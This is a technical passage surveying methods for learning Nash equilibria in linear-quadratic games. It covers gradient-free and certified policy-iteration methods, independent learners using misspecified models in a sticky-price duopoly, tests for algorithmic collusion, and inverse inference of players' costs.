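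1. Add a random matrix U of fixed size r to the gain K_i(t), play the whole game once and record the total cost c.
2. Repeat this L times and average (D/r²) c U, where D is the number of entries in K_i(t). This average estimates the gradient.
3. Estimate the state covariance from the same runs and take a natural gradient step.

With a single gain k, U is either r or −r, and the estimate averages out to

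(J(k + r) − J(k − r)) / (2r)

which is close to the slope of the cost J when r is small. The estimate is noisy because each run contributes a term of size J/r, even where the true slope is zero. With a cost of 1.2 and r = 0.1, each run contributes about 12 or −12, and averaging 200 runs still leaves a typical error of 0.85. Hambly and colleagues used 200 perturbations per time step in their two-player, five-step experiment, which comes to 2,000 plays of the game per round. They write that a convergence guarantee follows as it does for one player, but they do not spell out the proof.

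### A certificate based on the starting gains

*Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies continuous-time games in which the state can also jump, for example after an equipment failure or an insurance claim. The players' controls affect the size of both the jumps and the ordinary noise.

Their first method is a policy iteration that does not use A. Under the current gains, the fall in player i's expected cost-to-go over a short interval Δ must equal the cost it expects to pay during that interval:

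x(t)ᵀ P_i x(t) − E[x(t+Δ)ᵀ P_i x(t+Δ)] = expected cost between t and t+Δ

The players solve this for P_i using observed states. They then update all the gains together by solving one linear system, which still requires knowing the other system matrices and the distribution of the jumps.

The local tests described earlier require knowing the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues instead examine a ball of radius δ around the starting gains. Their certificate has three conditions, for some q below 1:

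- All gains in the ball are stabilising, and the linear system for the update has a unique solution.
- Everywhere in the ball, one round multiplies a small difference between two sets of gains by at most q.
- The first round moves the gains by some distance η of at most (1 − q)δ.

The gains then stay in the ball, which contains exactly one equilibrium. After l rounds, their distance from that equilibrium is at most qˡ η / (1 − q).

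The noiseless game dx/dt = 2x + u_1 + u_2, with all weights 1, shows how local this is. It has an equilibrium with gains of 3.73 and 0.27. If we divide changes in player 1's gain by 3.7 when measuring distance, the conditions hold for starting gains of 3.72 and 0.28, with δ = 0.05 and q = 0.75. Under the same measure, they fail for starting gains of 3 and 1, because any ball large enough for the first step would include gains that do not stabilise the system. The iteration still converges from there, so one can infer little from a failed check about whether it will converge. Checking the second condition with the formula that Wang and colleagues derive also requires knowing A.

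The second method, a form of Q-learning, requires no knowledge of the system matrices or the jumps. It estimates the cost of taking any controls now and following the current rules afterwards. The players record one batch of data under fixed rules with added exploration noise and reuse it in every round. The guarantee assumes exact regression, as if the players had unlimited data. Under that assumption, the method reproduces the policy iteration round by round and converges under the same certificate.

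### Players who do not know they have opponents

Chu and colleagues drop shared data altogether. Each player observes the state and its own controls, knows its own cost, and believes that it is alone. The true system is

x(t+1) = A_0 + A x(t) + B_1 u_1(t) + … + B_N u_N(t) + w(t)

where A_0 is a constant, but player i believes in

x(t+1) = A_0′ + A′ x(t) + B_i′ u_i(t) + noise

This model is wrong because it leaves out everyone else's controls. Player i treats their effects as part of the system or as noise, and uses a standard method for learning the LQR. Time is divided into epochs, each longer than the last by a factor that approaches some λ above 1. In every epoch, player i

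1. acts by a fixed rule with random pushes added, u_i = −K_i x + f_i + e_i v_i, where f_i is a constant, v_i is random with variance 1 and e_i sets the size of the pushes,
2. fits A_0′, A′, B_i′ and the noise variance at the end of the epoch by least squares, using that epoch's data only,
3. keeps its previous estimates if the new ones make its control problem unsolvable,
4. computes the best K_i and f_i for its estimated model, within set bounds,
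5. starts a longer epoch with smaller random pushes.

It discards older data because the most recent epoch best describes the environment it now faces.

### Why the wrong model can work

In the two-agent example, suppose player 2 uses the rule −k_2 x plus random pushes. The state then moves as

x(t+1) = (a − k_2) x(t) + u_1(t) + player 2's pushes + w(t)

Player 1's regression therefore estimates a − k_2, although player 1 thinks it is estimating a. With a = 1 and k_2 = 0.355, the estimate is 0.645. Player 1 needs this value to choose its gain, because its best response to k_2 is the solution of the one-player problem with a − k_2 in place of a. Player 2's pushes are independent of the state and of u_1, so to player 1 they look like extra noise, which does not change the best gain here.

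The same holds in general. Given enough data, player i's estimate of A′ approaches A minus the sum of the others' B_j K_j, and its estimate of A_0′ absorbs their constants. Each epoch therefore amounts to one round of simultaneous best responses, with errors from limited data and everyone's exploration.

Player 1 still needs random pushes of its own, to separate the effect of its control from that of the state.

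### The convergence theorem

Chu and colleagues prove that the rules converge to the equilibrium of the game with full information under four assumptions:

- Each player has a unique best response to any allowed rules of the others, and it varies continuously with those rules.
- One round of exact best responses, from any allowed rules, multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most some ζ below 1. This implies that the equilibrium is unique.
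- ‖A_cl‖ is below 1 for every allowed combination of gains.
- Small errors in a player's estimated model cause proportionally small errors in its rule.

The third assumption requires the system to be stable when nobody acts, because the allowed gains are all those up to a certain size, including zero. Even the two-agent example with a = 1 fails this requirement.

The theorem also limits how independent the players can be. They may choose different exploration schedules and need not update at exactly the same time, but their epochs must grow at the same rate λ, and the differences between their epoch lengths must stay bounded.

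Let player i's pushes in an epoch of length τ have a size proportional to τ^(−ν_i), with ν_i between 0 and 1/2. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance from equilibrium after t steps is then at most of order t^(−m), where m is the smallest of three numbers:

- **ln(1/ζ) / ln λ**, from the best responses. By time t the players have completed about ln t / ln λ rounds, each of which multiplies the error by at most ζ.
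- **1/2 minus the largest ν_i**, from estimation. If a player's pushes shrink quickly, its data contain less information about its own effect.
- **The smallest ν_i**, from the disturbance that the pushes themselves cause.

The last two balance at ν_i = 1/4, the usual schedule for a single learner. The error then shrinks like t^(−1/4), provided ζ is at most λ^(−1/4), which is 0.84 if the epochs double in length and 0.98 if they grow by 10 percent. A single learner achieves the same rate, but it is slow, since cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long. If the equilibrium is less stable, the error shrinks even more slowly, for example like t^(−0.07) with doubling epochs and ζ = 0.95.

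Chu and colleagues describe the theorem as the first convergence guarantee for learners of this kind in LQ games where all players act on a common state.

### When the assumptions fail

They also ran the algorithm on three games that violate the assumptions. Two are markets in which firms choose their output, and the third has a single number as its state and at least two equilibria.

| Game | What fails | Runs | State explodes | Rules oscillate | Rules converge |
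|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | Some allowed gains are unstable | 200 | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Four firms | The equilibrium is unstable under best responses | 200 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two players, several equilibria | Uniqueness, and some allowed gains are unstable | 100 | 35% | 36% | 29% |

In the four-firm market, numerical analysis suggested only one equilibrium, but the firms alternated between two other sets of rules, each the joint best response to the other. The cause is the same overshooting that affects simultaneous updates in known games. A firm's best-response gain falls by about 0.38 when one competitor's gain rises by 1, so it falls by more than 1 when all three competitors' gains rise by 1.

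In the third game, the runs that converged split between two equilibria. Five percent of all runs reached gains of 0.89 for player 1 and 0.50 for player 2, and 24 percent reached 0.37 and 1.14. The formulas for one-number games give a third equilibrium, with both gains near 0.69, but simultaneous best responses move away from it.

The oscillation is the same kind that simultaneous best responses produced in the game with a = 5. Here the players alternate between the pairs of gains (0.89, 1.14) and (0.37, 0.50). This cycle attracts nearby rules, as the equilibria do, so the outcome depends on where the players start and on chance.

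### Two firms in a market with sticky prices

The main experiments use the sticky-price market described at the start, with these numbers:

p(t+1) = s p(t) + (1 − s)(60 − 0.3 × total output) + noise

Firm i's profit in each period is (p(t+1) − c_i − q_i/2) q_i, where q_i is its output and c_i is its cost parameter, which is 20 for firm 1 and 30 for firm 2. Both firms discount future profits by a factor of 0.8 per period. The table gives long-run averages at equilibrium.

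| | Price adjusts quickly (s = 0.2) | Price adjusts slowly (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 48.82 | 48.02 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 395.62 | 386.24 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 168.71 | 160.08 |
| Total surplus | 772.63 | 784.42 |
| Concentration | 0.5220 | 0.5237 |

Total surplus is the firms' profits plus the benefit to consumers. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. The values here correspond to a split of about 60 to 40.

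When prices adjust slowly, a firm's output has little effect on the next price, so both firms produce more and earn lower profits. Their output also depends more on the current price, because it better predicts the next one. When the price rises by 1, each firm raises its output by 0.65 if s = 0.8 but by only 0.12 if s = 0.2.

Chu and colleagues ran 200 simulations at each of three levels of stickiness, with 130 updates per firm. These games satisfy all the assumptions, with ζ between 0.53 and 0.58. The errors shrank as a power of t, with exponents between −0.249 and −0.274, close to the predicted −0.25.

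Learning is slow in absolute terms, however. Each simulation covered about 720 million periods, and for s = 0.8 the fitted curve still gives an error of about 1 percent in the gains at the end. If a period lasted one minute, the simulation would span almost 1,400 years. A market would therefore spend a long time in transition, so outcomes during that time matter.

During the transition, both firms earned less than at equilibrium, whether prices adjusted quickly or slowly. Firm 1's shortfall was much larger when they adjusted slowly. Total surplus was slightly above its equilibrium level for s = 0.2 but stayed below it for s = 0.8. Concentration was too high in both cases, especially when prices adjusted slowly, and fell gradually. Chu and colleagues found similar patterns with other parameters and with more than two firms.

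### Publishing total output

A regulator could speed up learning by publishing the total output of all firms. Each firm can then subtract its own output to find its competitors' combined output, and run two regressions instead of one. The first estimates how the price responds to total output, and the second estimates how the competitors' output depends on the price. Combining the two gives the firm a better model for computing its best response.

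For s = 0.8, the firms' errors fell below 1 percent in about a sixth of the time, and the losses in profits and total surplus during learning were much smaller. The published figure lets a firm learn about the effect of output from the other firms' random variations as well as its own. The evidence for the speed-up is numerical, and Chu and colleagues leave a proof to future work.

They also tested the original algorithm on slightly nonlinear demand, raising total output to the power 0.9 or 1.1 in the price equation. The firms still fitted linear models, and their outputs settled within about 0.4 and 0.2 units (root mean square) of the equilibrium levels, respectively. Typical outputs were 10 to 30 units.

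### Do such learners come to collude?

One concern about pricing algorithms is that they may learn to keep prices high without agreement between firms. Chu and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Abada and Lambin as evidence that independent reinforcement learners can reach outcomes that look collusive. Several studies also report collusive behaviour by learners in repeated output games.

The firms' rules in these experiments converge to the competitive equilibrium, with a price of 48.82 for s = 0.2 and 48.02 for s = 0.8. The price would be higher, about 50.5, if the firms held their outputs constant at the levels that maximise their joint profit. Before the rules converge, the average price is below the equilibrium level for s = 0.2 and fluctuates around it for s = 0.8.

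The algorithm gives firms little opportunity to collude. A firm's rule depends only on the current price, so it cannot remember a deviation and punish it later, as the players with memory did in the two-step example. Under the theorem's assumptions, the firms also have only one equilibrium to reach. The result therefore does not extend to algorithms that use past prices or learn in other ways, but it does show that not knowing one's competitors is not enough to produce collusion.

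### Inferring the players' costs from their play

An outside observer may instead know the system and see how the players act, but not know what they want. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* solves this problem for continuous-time games, assuming that the players are already at an equilibrium in linear rules and that the observer sees states and controls without error.

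Since u_i = −K_i x at every moment, regressing each player's controls on the state recovers the gain K_i exactly, provided that the observed states vary in every direction.

The costs are harder. Once the gains are known, the coupled Riccati equations become linear in the cost weights. Eliminating P_i leaves

M_i θ_i = 0

where θ_i lists the weights in player i's cost and the matrix M_i depends only on the gains and the system. Every solution with weights of the right signs is a cost that explains the observed play, and the observer can work out the set for each player separately.

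This set always contains more than one cost, because multiplying all of a player's weights by the same positive number never changes its behaviour. Usually it also contains costs that are not multiples of each other. For example, with two players, one control each and two state components, player i's cost has five independent weights if it can also depend on the other player's effort, but only two equations constrain them.

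The paper's simulated example has two players and a single number as the state, so there is one equation for three weights. From 20 simulated paths, the method recovered the gains, 1.3515 and 1.2080. The researchers then drew 1,000 admissible costs for each player, none of them the true one, and combined them into a million pairs. Every pair satisfied the equilibrium conditions at the observed gains, up to rounding error.

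The ambiguity matters when an observer wants to predict what a player would do in a new situation. In the two-agent example with a = 1, both gains are 0.355 and player 1's true cost is x² + u_1². But the same play is consistent with a cost of 0.5x² + u_1² + 3.96u_2². Player 2's effort is a fixed multiple of the state, so the two costs are equal as long as player 2 keeps its rule. If player 2 stopped acting, player 1 would choose a gain of 0.618 under the true cost and 0.5 under the alternative.

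Watching player 1 respond to an opponent with a different gain would give a second equation, which would separate these two costs but not determine their overall scale. Even the true costs may not be enough to predict play, because the observed gains may be only one of the game's equilibria.
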